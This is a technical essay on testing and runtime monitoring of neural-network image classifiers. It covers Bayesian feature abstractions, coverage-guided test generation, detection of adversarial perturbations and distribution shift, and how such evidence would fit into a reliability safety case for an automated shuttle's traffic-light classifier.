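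Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and the feature is 0.6 × (pixel 1) + 0.8 × (pixel 2). Its value is 0.7, and the target interval starts at 1.0. Raising both pixels by 0.3 / 1.4, or about 0.21, reaches the interval, while changing only the second would require an increase of 0.375. The solver therefore spreads the change over both pixels. To target a table entry instead of an interval, the program adds conditions that put the parent features in the right intervals.

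In a real network, the solution often misses its target and can be further from it than the original image was. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to approximations in the calculation, including reducing a layer to a few features. Their published conditions for ReLU may also contribute, because they only require a neuron's output to be at least zero and at least its weighted sum, so the solver can choose a larger output than the network would produce.

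The program can keep images that miss their targets, because they may be useful starting points for later attempts. Berthier and colleagues also tried holding the layer's other features at their original values. They compared 40 runs with this restriction and 40 without it, and the restriction brought the new images closer to their targets overall. It made little difference in a network with a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each group of neurons.

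### Long plateaus in the first experiments

Berthier and colleagues ran the program 360 times for each measure on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each run started with 10, 100 or 1,000 images and lasted at most 100 iterations. In the feature coverage runs, between 10% and 60% of iterations produced a new test. Coverage rose in steps, often with long plateaus between them, and its growth did not track the number of new tests. The choice between PCA and ICA for extracting features made no apparent difference.

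Plateaus occur because an image can move most of the way towards an interval without changing the score. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not register such small improvements. Many dependence coverage runs also stopped early. Some had run out of new combinations of target and starting image. Others had reached full dependence coverage even though some intervals remained unreached, because the entries for those intervals count as covered.

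The program found most of its adversarial examples in the first 30 to 40 iterations, and mainly when the abstraction had outer intervals. Berthier and colleagues take this as a sign that outer intervals help find corner cases. They do not report how many adversarial examples each run found, or whether random changes of the same size to the same images would have produced as many.

### Weighted coverage and the number of failures

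Feature coverage treats all features as equally important. Alshareef instead gives each feature a weight based on how much the abstraction's probabilities change when its values are disturbed. The weights add up to 1, and weighted feature coverage is

Σ (feature's weight) × (share of its intervals covered)

The program also targets the features with the largest weights first. Alshareef tested this on a Fashion-MNIST network with 89% validation accuracy and a CIFAR-10 network with 81%, starting with 10 or 100 images. Without weights, only two of 256 runs reached full feature coverage, and the typical final coverage score was about 0.87. In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues point out that the missing 13% could include features vital to the network's decisions.

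Weighted scores were generally higher, but part of the increase comes from the scoring method. If the tests cover all of one feature's intervals and half of another's, the score is 0.75 with equal weights, but 0.9 if the first feature has a weight of 0.8. Combined scores are also hard to compare because the unweighted version multiplies feature and dependence coverage, while Alshareef's weighted version averages them for every feature that has parents. If the two are 0.85 and 0.80, the product is 0.68 and the average is 0.825.

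Counting failures gives a fairer comparison. Alshareef reports detailed results for three abstractions of the Fashion-MNIST network, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. The table shows the total for each measure.

| Measure guiding the search | Tests generated | New intervals or combinations reached | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage | 75 | 6 | 1 |
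| Weighted feature coverage | 83 | 9 | 3 |
| Dependence coverage | 90 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted dependence coverage | 103 | 4 | 1 |

The weighted search produced 4 adversarial examples in 186 tests, and the unweighted search produced 1 in 165. If weighting made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 23% of the time. Alshareef claims only that the weighted measures find a comparable number of adversarial examples. The experiments show higher scores on a new measure, but not that the weighted search finds more failures.

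Some of the starting scores are also hard to explain. One abstraction had nine features with seven intervals each, and its ten starting images gave a feature coverage of 0.8095, or 51 of 63 intervals. Only 45 of the 63 lie within the range of the training data. Either the ten images reached at least six outer intervals, which seems unlikely, or the software counted intervals that no image had reached. It could do this if it fills empty table rows with default probabilities, which could give every interval of a child node a calculated probability above ε. An assessor should count the images in each interval directly instead of relying on the calculated probabilities.

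### The dispute over coverage and failures

The main objection to these measures comes from research on neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. Researchers introduced it in 2017 with the program DeepXplore, and many variants followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes measures based on clusters of neuron outputs, combinations of neurons within a layer, and paths across several layers.

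Critics soon questioned whether higher coverage helps find failures. According to Alshareef and colleagues, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images in a test set. They also cite two later studies that found only a limited link between coverage and robustness. They use these results to argue for measuring coverage of features rather than neurons, but in their own experiments they do not measure how feature coverage correlates with failures.

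Supporters of coverage have often evaluated it on adversarial examples, assuming that a good measure should score them higher than ordinary images. Kim and colleagues reject this assumption. A test set of only edge cases may reveal many failures but leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so it could reasonably have low coverage. Their argument also weakens the critics' case, because a measure of the range of behaviour tested need not predict how many failures the tests find. But a developer who defends coverage this way can no longer present a high score as evidence that few failures remain.

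In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage measures on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contain noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. The measures were better at recognising variety, tracking the diversity of the test data in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56% more adversarial examples according to the abstract, but 3.35% more according to the introduction.

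However, Kim and colleagues describe a measure called Input Domain Coverage as correlating strongly with fault detection. It uses a variational autoencoder to compress the inputs into a few features, then checks how many combinations of those features the tests include. The Bayesian abstraction is similar, but it takes its features from the hidden layers of the network under test instead of from a separate model of the inputs.

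Researchers need to test directly whether test sets with higher coverage of the abstraction's own features reveal more failures. They could draw many test sets from labelled images, calculate each set's feature coverage and count its failures. The sets should be the same size because larger ones tend to have both higher coverage and more failures. Comparing them with sets chosen for low network confidence would show whether the abstraction adds anything to a simpler method.

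### Why generated tests cannot be pooled with random ones

Even if high coverage did help to find failures, the generated tests could not be included in an estimate of λ. An assessor with 10,000 random photographs and 2,000 generated ones might mistakenly count them as 12,000 tests, although Berthier and colleagues do not propose this.

Suppose the network misclassifies 24 of the random photographs, a rate of 0.0024. If it also misclassifies 40 of the generated images, the pooled rate is 64 / 12,000, or 0.0053. If it classifies all of them correctly, the pooled rate is 0.0020. The network and its operational profile are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the generated images.

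DeepEST also favours likely failures, but it can correct for this because each image's probability of being selected is known. DeepConcolic has no such probabilities. It generates images by solving an optimisation problem, and a camera might never produce them. The images are also not independent, since a run that starts with ten photographs may create dozens of variations on them.

The starting images can't be counted as random tests either, because the program selects only images that the network classifies correctly. An assessor who mistook a starting set of 100 for a random sample would calculate a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3%, even though Alshareef's CIFAR-10 network is wrong on 19% of validation images.

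Generated failures are still useful to developers, who can investigate the cause and retrain the network before the random tests begin.

### Using coverage gaps to choose new tests

Coverage can support a reliability estimate indirectly, by showing which learned behaviour the tests have never exercised. Suppose none of the traffic-light network's test images fell in a particular interval. The operator checks 200,000 independent unlabelled recordings from the operational profile and finds that 400, or 0.2%, fall in it. Failures there could raise λ by up to about 0.002, which is 20 times the component's target of one in 10,000. People then label 300 randomly chosen recordings from the interval. If the network classifies all of them correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is about 1%, and failures there could then raise λ by only about 0.00002.

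If none of the 200,000 recordings falls in the interval, the interval's share of inputs is below about 0.000015 with 95% confidence. Even if the network always failed there, those failures would use up only 15% of the target.

Some gaps may be impossible to fill because, for example, no realistic photograph would reach an outer interval. Berthier and colleagues give no way to distinguish an interval that the testers missed from one that no real input can reach, so full coverage would not be a reasonable requirement for a safety case. The safety case could instead include, for each gap, how often the interval occurs in the recordings and how many labelled images from it the network has classified.

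## Can the abstraction show when an assessment no longer applies?

A failure probability holds only for its own operational profile, which is why the evening van's λ was about five times the shuttle's. Even a vehicle that never leaves its route will meet new conditions as the seasons change, the city replaces its lamps and the camera lens ages. An operator can't measure the error rate directly, because nobody labels the images the vehicle receives in use, but can monitor the hidden features, which need no labels.

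Berthier and colleagues propose two monitors. One flags any image to which the abstraction assigns probability zero, to find individual outliers. The other recalculates the probability tables from data recorded during use and compares them with the original tables, to detect covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur. Neither monitor can detect a change in the correct label for an image, for example if a new traffic rule gives a flashing light another meaning, because the image's features stay the same.

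The experiments in the 2021 paper concern test generation only. Berthier and colleagues report no experiment with either monitor.

### Flagging images with probability zero

If any table entry for an image is zero, the image's probability is zero. In the earlier example with eight photographs, a new photograph with A high, B high and C low would get a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0 = 0, and the monitor would flag it.

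Berthier and colleagues call the abstraction sound because it never flags an image used to fill its tables. This guarantee does not cover new images, which cause the monitor's false alarms in use. The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Suppose that after 60,000 training images, 600 entries in one table have a count of exactly one. Then about 600 / 60,000, or 1%, of new images from the same source will fall in an entry with a count of zero. An abstraction with three features in each of three layers has six conditional tables, so if all six are like this one, it could flag up to about 6% of ordinary images.

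The monitor can also miss unusual combinations of features in the same layer, because the abstraction has no arrows between them. None of the eight photographs had both A and B low, yet the abstraction gives that combination a probability of 0.125. The monitor flags it if the engineer filled the empty row in C's table with zeros, but not if the engineer used equal probabilities. For features in the last chosen layer, there is no later table that could reveal an unusual combination.

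### Choosing a threshold after smoothing

Smoothing removes the zeros, so the engineer has to choose a probability below which the monitor raises an alarm. In the invented example below, A has two intervals, its child C has three, and the engineer fills the tables from 1,000 photographs. Smoothing adds one to every count, so the probability that A is low becomes 601 / 1,002, and the probability that C is high when A is low becomes 1 / 603. The last two columns show where new images fall when they come from the assessed profile and when they show an unfamiliar type of lamp.

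| A | C | Training photographs | Probability | After smoothing | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 40% |
| high | low | 2 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.2% | 20% |
| low | middle | 30 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 3.0% | 15% |
| high | middle | 38 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 3.8% | 10% |
| high | high | 360 | 0.360 | 0.358 | 36.0% | 5% |
| low | low | 570 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 56.9% | 10% |

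Raising the threshold catches more of the unfamiliar images but also flags more of the familiar ones.

| Alarm if probability is below | False alarms | Unfamiliar images caught | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.035 | 3.3% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 7.1% | 85% | 15% |

False alarms matter more when unfamiliar images are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, a threshold of 0.01 catches 60 of them and raises about 300 false alarms. A threshold of 0.05 catches 25 more but raises about 6,800 more false alarms.

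The right threshold depends on the abstraction. With nine features and five intervals each, there are nearly two million combinations, so the average probability is about 0.0000005 and even common images can have very low values. The engineer can set the threshold by running the monitor on ordinary images that were not used to fill the tables and choosing the value that flags, say, 1% of them.

### Comparing refilled tables

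The operator can see which features have changed by comparing refilled tables, but not from a single drift score. If the assessor has failure rates for strata based on those features, they can also re-estimate λ by weighting the rates by the strata's new shares.

Berthier and colleagues compare the new tables with those from the training data. For a reliability claim, the new tables should instead be compared with tables filled from the assessed operational profile. Training sets are often balanced, so the tables for the shuttle, which has clear days 90% of the time, would differ from the training tables on its first day in service, even if the assessment was valid.

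The paper gives no rule for how large a difference should count as a shift. Refilled tables will always differ a little by chance. If an interval holds 20% of the inputs, its share in a random sample of 1,000 will usually lie between 17.5% and 22.5%. An abstraction with nine features and five intervals has 3,765 table entries. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 188 alarms even with no shift, so the operator needs either a stricter level for each entry or one overall test.

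Stricter tests need more images to detect a change. Suppose a rare group of inputs doubles from 1% to 2% of the total, which raised λ by about 42% in the earlier example with three strata. An operator who watches only that group needs about 1,400 independent images for a 90% chance of noticing. An operator who tests all 3,765 entries, and allows a 5% chance of any false alarm, needs roughly 3,800. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so collecting enough images could take many journeys, during which the vehicle would run at the higher failure rate.

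### Weighting features by shifting them

Alshareef and colleagues studied how the abstraction's probabilities respond to artificial changes. They calculated the probability of each image in a sample. They then took one feature, moved every image's value for it to a neighbouring interval, and recalculated the probabilities without refilling the tables. If an interval had two neighbours, the program chose one at random. They used the distance between the two lists of probabilities to measure how sensitive the abstraction was to that feature.

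For an abstraction of a digit classifier with two features in each of three layers, they give several distances. One is the correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two lists. They convert the distances d into weights with the softmax formula:

weight of feature f = e^(d_f) / (sum of e^d over all features)

| Feature | Correlation distance | Softmax weight | Distance divided by total |
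|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.079 |
| Layer 1, second | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.248 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.332 | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.395 | 0.182 | 0.219 |
| Layer 3, first | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.094 |
| Layer 3, second | 0.318 | 0.169 | 0.176 |

The last column uses the formula in Alshareef's thesis, although the worked example in the thesis still lists the softmax weights. The choice matters because softmax depends on the scale of the distances. Summing the absolute differences for the same six features gives distances from 150 to 360, and softmax then assigns almost all the weight to one feature. The mean squared differences are all below 0.000003, and softmax gives each feature a weight of one sixth. Dividing by the total avoids this dependence on scale.

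The weights describe the abstraction and its data. The program again changes nothing inside the neural network, so a large weight does not show that the network relies on the feature.

### Detecting attacks on a whole dataset

Alshareef and colleagues also tested whether the abstraction responds to adversarial examples. They used a digit classifier with 99.38% validation accuracy and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.00%. For each, they filled the tables of many abstractions from 20,000 training images, then compared 10,000 validation images with perturbed versions made by six attacks:

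- The fast gradient sign method changes the pixels in a single step, in the direction that most increases the network's error.
- Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. One version limited the change to any pixel to 0.1, and another limited the total change, measured as a straight-line distance, to 10.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack, also in two versions, searches for a small change that alters the label.
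- DeepFool searches for a small change by repeatedly moving the image towards the nearest decision boundary.

The main results use three distances between the lists of probabilities: the straight-line (L2) distance, the cosine distance, and a measure of how badly one list predicts the other. All three showed a shift for every attack on both datasets, except in some cases for Carlini and Wagner's attack. This may be because that attack makes small changes, but DeepFool is also designed to make small changes, and all three distances showed a shift for it.

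The choice of intervals made a noticeable difference, but the feature extraction method did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the L2 distance revealed the shift when the abstraction had five intervals of equal width. The results are charts of distances with no alarm threshold, so they do not give detection or false-alarm rates.

The comparison would be hard to repeat in a moving car, because the distances pair each attacked image with its original, and an operator has no clean copy of an attacked image. Pairing images from two unrelated samples can suggest a shift where none exists. For example, if three images have probabilities of 0.020, 0.001 and 0.010, and the next three have 0.001, 0.010 and 0.020, the L2 distance is 0.023 even though the two sets of values are identical. Alshareef also lists the Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distributions and would avoid this problem.

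The experiment perturbed every image in the set. If an attacker changed only 1% of them, the L2 distance would fall to about a tenth. A difference between two sets is also weak evidence about any single image, since an attacked image can have a probability well within the ordinary range. Alshareef and colleagues note that some adversarial inputs may even match the abstraction too well, and a monitor that flags only low probabilities would miss them.

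### Monitors that watch the neurons

Other monitors use the neurons' values without first reducing them to a few features. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record which ReLU neurons in a late layer are active for each correctly classified training image, and store these on–off patterns separately for each label. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted label in more than a chosen number of neurons.

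For a digit classifier that mislabelled 1.19% of its validation images, they report the share of images flagged and the share of flagged images that it had mislabelled. The other columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
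| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

They also built a monitor for the stop sign class in a network that classifies German traffic signs. It flagged 32.92% of images when it required an exact match and 4.58% when three neurons could differ. The proportion of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages would fit a sample as small as 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 alarms in the first case and 6 among 11 in the second. If the sample was that small, allowing three differences removed 66 false alarms and missed only two more errors, but such small counts are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on other images.

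In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record ranges of neuron values instead of on–off patterns. For each label, they sort the training images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster, bounded by the smallest and largest value of every neuron. If a new image falls outside all the boxes for its predicted label, the monitor outputs "do not know". They trained networks on some of the classes in four image datasets and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. On MNIST, with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images, but larger boxes also accept more novel images. Checking an image took less than a millisecond.

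The method most similar to the Bayesian abstraction is probably the monitor in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), which records the interval that contains each neuron's value. It can use two bits to encode four intervals. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the number of differing bits then loses its physical meaning. In an ordinary binary code, for instance, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while the more distant intervals 00 and 10 differ in one.

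Monitoring every neuron can reveal changes that the Bayesian abstraction discards. In the earlier example with three neurons, photograph 5 has values of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5. An image with values of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 has the same values for features A and B, because the changes in the first two neurons cancel out. A box around the neuron values from the eight photographs would exclude this image, since the first neuron never exceeded 1.2 in those photographs. The abstraction could detect the change only if it put a later feature in an unusual interval.

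Boxes have the opposite weakness, because they accept an unusual combination of values if each value lies within its range. The abstraction can flag an unusual combination of intervals in successive layers, and it also records how common each interval is, which a box does not. To find out which weakness matters more, researchers would have to run the monitors on the same networks and images and compare their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

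### Alarms and failures

An alarm means that an image is unusual by the monitor's measure, but the network may still classify it correctly. Cheng and colleagues stress that every alarm from their monitor is genuine, in the sense that training produced no similar pattern. Even so, when their digit monitor required an exact match, the network had classified 89% of the flagged images correctly.

A network can also fail without triggering an alarm, as happened with 31% of the errors in the same test. For example, a green light misread as red can produce values in the same intervals as real red lights. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that boxes have this limitation, because a novel image can produce values that fall inside one.

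The same is true of a change in the whole profile. Moving the classifier from the evening van to the daytime shuttle would be a large shift, but λ would fall to about a fifth. Conversely, λ can rise while every table stays the same if a new type of lamp produces familiar features but the network often misclassifies it.

### Using an alarm rate in a reliability claim

One way to use the alarms is to change what the claim covers. If the vehicle switches to a safe fallback after each alarm, the assessor can make a claim about failures that occur without one:

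P(failure without alarm) = λ × (1 − share of failures caught)

For the digit classifier with an exact match, the probability of a failure without an alarm is 0.0119 × 0.31, or about 0.0037, but the fallback has to handle 7.66% of all inputs. With two differences allowed, the fallback handles only 0.6%, but the probability of a failure without an alarm is about 0.0100, barely lower than with no monitor.

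The assessor can test the network and monitor together on labelled images drawn from the operational profile, counting only failures without an alarm. The assessor must fix the monitor's threshold first. Cheng and colleagues used validation images to decide how many neurons could differ, so an assessor would need fresh images for an unbiased result. For the target of one failure in 10,000, the assessor would still need about 30,000 labelled images without such a failure. The claim must also include the fallback's failures. If 7.66% of inputs trigger the fallback and it fails once in every 1,000 uses, it contributes 0.0000766 failures per input, about three quarters of the permitted total.

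If the vehicle has no fallback, the assessor can use the alarm rate to bound the effect of a shift. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of inputs during the assessment and 3% after the vehicle moves to a new region. If the assessor assumes that the network fails on every flagged input, those inputs contribute 0.03 to λ. If people label 300 randomly chosen flagged images and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among flagged images is about 1%, and their contribution falls to about 0.0003. That is still three times the target. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate among unflagged images has not changed, and checking this requires labeling some of them.

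A period without a shift alarm can support the claim that the assessment still applies, but how strongly depends on the monitor's record. Suppose the assessor believes there is a 10% chance of a harmful shift in any month, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of months without one. If it detects 90% of harmful shifts, a silent month reduces the probability of one to

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.012

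If the monitor detects only half of these shifts, the probability after a month without an alarm is 0.055. To justify the 90% figure, the assessor would need examples of realistic shifts that raised λ above the claimed bound, such as recordings from other cities or seasons, with labels to confirm the increase. Detecting all of 29 independent examples would support a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, but only for shifts like those in the examples.

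## How would the safety argument be written, and what evidence would it need?

A monitor with a known detection rate supports one claim in a safety case. The case must also state how reliable the classifier has to be, show that the classifier is that reliable, and defend every assumption. The example here is a shuttle that uses the traffic-light classifier on fixed routes in one district, and whose operator later wants to run it in a second. The shuttle's figures are all invented.

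### From a vehicle target to a classifier target

A classifier does no physical harm by itself, so Dong and colleagues begin by asking how safe the whole vehicle has to be. Existing regulation offers several principles. UK law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for new medical devices. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark for many learning systems. However, they warn that the necessary performance records may be lacking for the divers and remote operators who do the underwater vehicle's job today.

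Suppose human-driven shuttles on these routes run a red light and collide once in every 10 million approaches to a traffic light. The operator adopts this rate as the limit for the automated shuttle.

The engineers then carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines each data flow in the vehicle and uses guide words such as "no value", "too late" and "wrong value" to imagine what could go wrong. In the study of the underwater vehicle, a misclassification could send a wrong value from object detection to path planning and cause a collision with the equipment under inspection. The mitigations included acoustic guidance and keeping a larger distance when the vehicle is uncertain. For the shuttle, the dangerous wrong value is "green" for a red light, and one mitigation could be a radar that detects crossing traffic and stops the shuttle. A mitigation can create new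 hazards, such as braking for no reason, so the team repeats the study after adding one.

The team writes each hazard as a chain of events from cause to consequence, and the chains together form a fault tree. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the next event, whose probability is then roughly the sum of theirs. An AND gate joins events when the next event requires all of them, and the team multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the events before it.

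| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Collision after running a red light (the limit) | 1 in 10 million approaches |
| Part of the limit reserved for all other causes | 1 in 20 million approaches |
| Part of the limit available for a misread light | 1 in 20 million approaches |
| Another vehicle is in the way, given a misread light | 1 in 100 |
| The radar fails to stop the shuttle, given both | 1 in 20 |

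A misread light leads to a collision only if the last two events also occur, so λ × 1/100 × 1/20 must be at most 1 in 20 million. The classifier's target is therefore at most one error in 10,000 approaches.

Dong and colleagues expect engineers to vary such numbers until they find a practical combination. Some studies of self-driving cars set the limit 100 times lower than the human rate. That would lower the classifier's target to one in a million and raise the number of failure-free tests from 30,000 to about 3 million. The target also depends on the conditional probabilities. If the engineers replaced the radar with a second camera, low sun could blind both cameras, and the backup might fail in half of the cases in which the classifier errs. Under the original limit, the target would then be one in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues call setting targets for individual channels an open challenge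 because an input that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other.

In this tree, λ covers only red lights that the classifier labels green, and each approach to a light counts as one input. Dong and colleagues similarly count only the image in which an object first appears clearly enough in the camera's view, so that successive inputs are closer to independent. Their template includes separate claims for locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it, but leaves them undeveloped. The shuttle's safety argument would need all three, because a bound on λ does not cover a light that the detector finds too late.

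The target can also be wrong because the requirements are incomplete. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a difference between the intended and specified functions a semantic gap, and argue that such gaps reduce confidence that a safety case reflects the safety achieved. If the specification covers only red, amber and green signals, the classifier could meet its target and the shuttle could still drive through a signal that has lost power. No analysis of the classifier's hidden features would supply the missing requirement.

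### The argument from top to bottom

The shuttle's safety case could then make six main claims:

1. The shuttle is acceptably safe at traffic lights on its routes.
2. It meets all its safety requirements, including the limit on collisions. Side claim: the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.
3. The classifier labels a red light green on at most one approach in 10,000. Side claims: the fault tree includes every important cause, and its probabilities are right.
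4. In the first district, this bound holds with 95% confidence because the classifier made no such error on 30,000 approaches. Side claims: the approaches are an independent random sample from the operational profile, their labels are correct, and the shuttle carries the network that the engineers tested.
5. In the second district, the same bound holds because the operator has reweighted the test results by stratum and added tests where necessary.
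6. The operator will notice a change in conditions that makes either bound too low.

The first three claims follow Dong and colleagues' template. Their argument then goes through the steps of their cell-based model, with each modelling assumption as a side claim, whereas the shuttle's case relies on random testing. The Bayesian abstraction supports only claims 5 and 6. If it were useless, the operator would need another monitor and a new test for the second district, but the evidence for the first district would still be valid.

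When the tests produce no failures, reweighting gives a bound instead of an estimate. Let nᵢ be the number of tests in stratum i and rᵢ its failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures at all is about e^−(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …), which is at least 5% only if the sum in the exponent is at most 3. Under that condition, λ is largest when all the failures lie in the stratum with the fewest tests relative to its share of inputs. The 95% upper bound is therefore

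λ ≤ 3 × (largest value of share / tests in any stratum)

| Stratum | Share, first district | Failure-free tests | Share, second district | 3 × new share / tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 27,000 | 89% | 0.000099 |
| Uncommon | 9% | 2,700 | 9% | 0.000100 |
| Rare | 1% | 300 | 2% | 0.000200 |

The bound for the second district is 0.0002, twice the target, because of the rare stratum. If the classifier passes 300 more tests in that stratum, the bound returns to 0.0001. Reaching the same bound with a new random test in the second district would take 30,000 labelled approaches.

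### The claims that the abstraction adds

Saving 29,700 labels requires new claims in the safety case, and the monitor requires others. The acceptance thresholds in the table are illustrative, and a real case would have to derive them from its target.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How to collect it | Acceptance test | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings represent the second district's operational profile | Recordings with time, place and weather | Drive a shuttle with the same camera to the planned timetable on random days for a year | Shares of night, rain and low sun match independent records to within 1 percentage point | Recordings from one season, or a later change of route |
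| Features and intervals are stable across refits | Abstractions fitted to resampled data | Refit 20 times and reassign every recording | 99% of recordings stay in the matching stratum, and no refit gives a bound above the target | Features that mix differently in each refit |
| The abstraction agrees with the network | Both models' labels on held-out operational data | Run both on recordings that played no part in fitting | 299 agreements in 299 random recordings from every stratum, and again for real red lights | A high average that hides one poor stratum |
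| Each stratum's failure rate is low enough | Labelled approaches, analysed by stratum | Sample at random within each stratum | No red light labelled green, and 3 × share / tests at most 0.0001 | A single such error, or labellers who choose clear images |
| Failure rates carry over to the second district | Survey of signals, and new labelled approaches | Inspect every signal and label 3,000 random approaches | No unfamiliar lamp or layout, and no errors | A lamp that produces familiar features but that the network misreads |
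| Unobserved combinations of intervals are rare | Unlabelled recordings from the second district | Count combinations that never occurred in the first district | None in 300,000 independent recordings | New combinations, or video frames counted as independent |
| The monitor's miss rate is known | Labelled examples of harmful shifts | Record in other cities and seasons, and with ageing cameras | All 29 of 29 independent examples detected | Harmful shifts that leave the features unchanged |
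| The tool is correct | Independent implementations and examples worked by hand | Run both programs on recordings from both districts | Identical strata for every recording | Different image processing in the two districts |

If nobody has yet driven the new routes, and so no representative recordings exist, Dong and colleagues suggest starting with data from similar products, adjusting the mix using expert knowledge, and adding simulated images. The safety argument must then also show that the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. Dong and colleagues consider simulation defensible only if its fidelity is justified, it covers enough scenarios, and it is checked by some real-world testing.

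**Stability.** If two PCA features have almost the same variance, a slightly different set of images can swap their order or replace them with mixtures of the two. The engineers can avoid this in daily use by freezing one version of the features and boundaries. Any fixed division of the inputs, even an arbitrary one, gives a valid stratified estimate.

An arbitrary division weakens the case for reweighting. Suppose a refit on different images puts 0.5% of the first district's inputs and 3% of the second's in the rare stratum. The stratum then has only 150 of the original tests, and the bound becomes 3 × 0.03 / 150, or 0.0006, instead of 0.0002. If the bound depends this much on which images the engineers happened to use, the strata may not reflect anything that keeps a failure rate constant between districts.

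The two models can agree on 99.5% of all inputs and still disagree often in a rare stratum. For example, if the stratum makes up 1% of inputs and the models agree on 99.9% of the rest, they need to agree on only 60% of the stratum to reach 99.5% overall. To show at least 99% agreement in a stratum with 95% confidence, the engineers need 299 random recordings from it with no disagreements. They also need a separate check on real red lights, which requires true labels.

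Agreement matters only if the safety case uses the abstraction to describe the network, for example to explain which features lead to the label green. The strata in claim 5 do not depend on agreement. If an engineer used only the features and intervals, without the arrows or probability tables, this row could be dropped from the table.

If the program calculated the wrong features but applied the same calculation to every image, the error would do little damage, because the strata would still be a fixed division of the inputs. An error that affected the two districts differently would be worse. For example, if the program rescaled the pixels in only one district's recordings, similar images from the two districts would fall in different strata.

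This row belongs in the table because a second calculation can catch problems like the apparent errors in Dong and colleagues' bounds and Alshareef's coverage scores. Dong and colleagues did such a check on CORONET, a decision tree that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Their estimate of its failure probability matched one from 100,000 simple random samples. The match supports the calculation, although both methods could have used the wrong operational profile.

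### Evidence that can fail together

Because the abstraction uses the network's own neurons, and usually its training data, a weakness in the network can affect several pieces of evidence at once.

Suppose the second district has flickering lamps, so that in some images a lit red lamp looks dark and a reflection below it looks green. If the hidden layers produce the same values for these images as for real green lights, the images fall in a familiar stratum and the monitor raises no alarm. The abstraction and the network both classify the light as green, and coverage is complete because earlier tests already reached those intervals.

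A reviewer might count the silent monitor, the high agreement and the full coverage as three independent reassurances. Suppose that the reviewer initially gives a 10% chance to a hidden weakness of this kind, and that each check would reveal it 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss the weakness is 0.3³, or 0.027, and the reviewer's remaining doubt is

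0.10 × 0.027 / (0.10 × 0.027 + 0.90) = 0.003

If all three checks use the same features and so miss the same weaknesses, the second and third add no evidence. The chance of a miss stays at 0.3, and the remaining doubt is about 3.2%, more than ten times as high as with independent checks.

Separate datasets remove part of this dependence. The engineers can train the network on one set, fit the features and boundaries to a second, choose the monitor's threshold on a third and measure failure rates on a fourth. This prevents the monitor from looking better than it is and can also reveal problems with the training data. Berthier and colleagues suggest that if engineers fill the tables using a representative dataset, low-probability entries may point to training images unlike those the network receives in use. A network can memorise such images, which may harm its performance on new ones.

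Changing the fitting dataset cannot restore information that the network has discarded. If two images produce the same values in the chosen layers, every feature calculated from those values is also the same. The operator therefore needs another source for an independent view of the inputs. Dong and colleagues' variational autoencoder offers some independence because it does not use the classifier's layers. The city's records of lamp types would be more independent still, because they don't come from the camera.

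The same applies to the true labels. In strong glare, people who label the images may make the same mistake as the network. Suppose the classifier labels four red lights green in its 30,000 tests, and the labellers do too. The test record would then show no errors and give a bound of 0.0001, but counting the four errors would raise the bound to about 0.0003. Relabelling the same images might not reveal the errors, but the signal controller's log would, because it records when each lamp was lit.

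### When do the extra claims cost more than they save?

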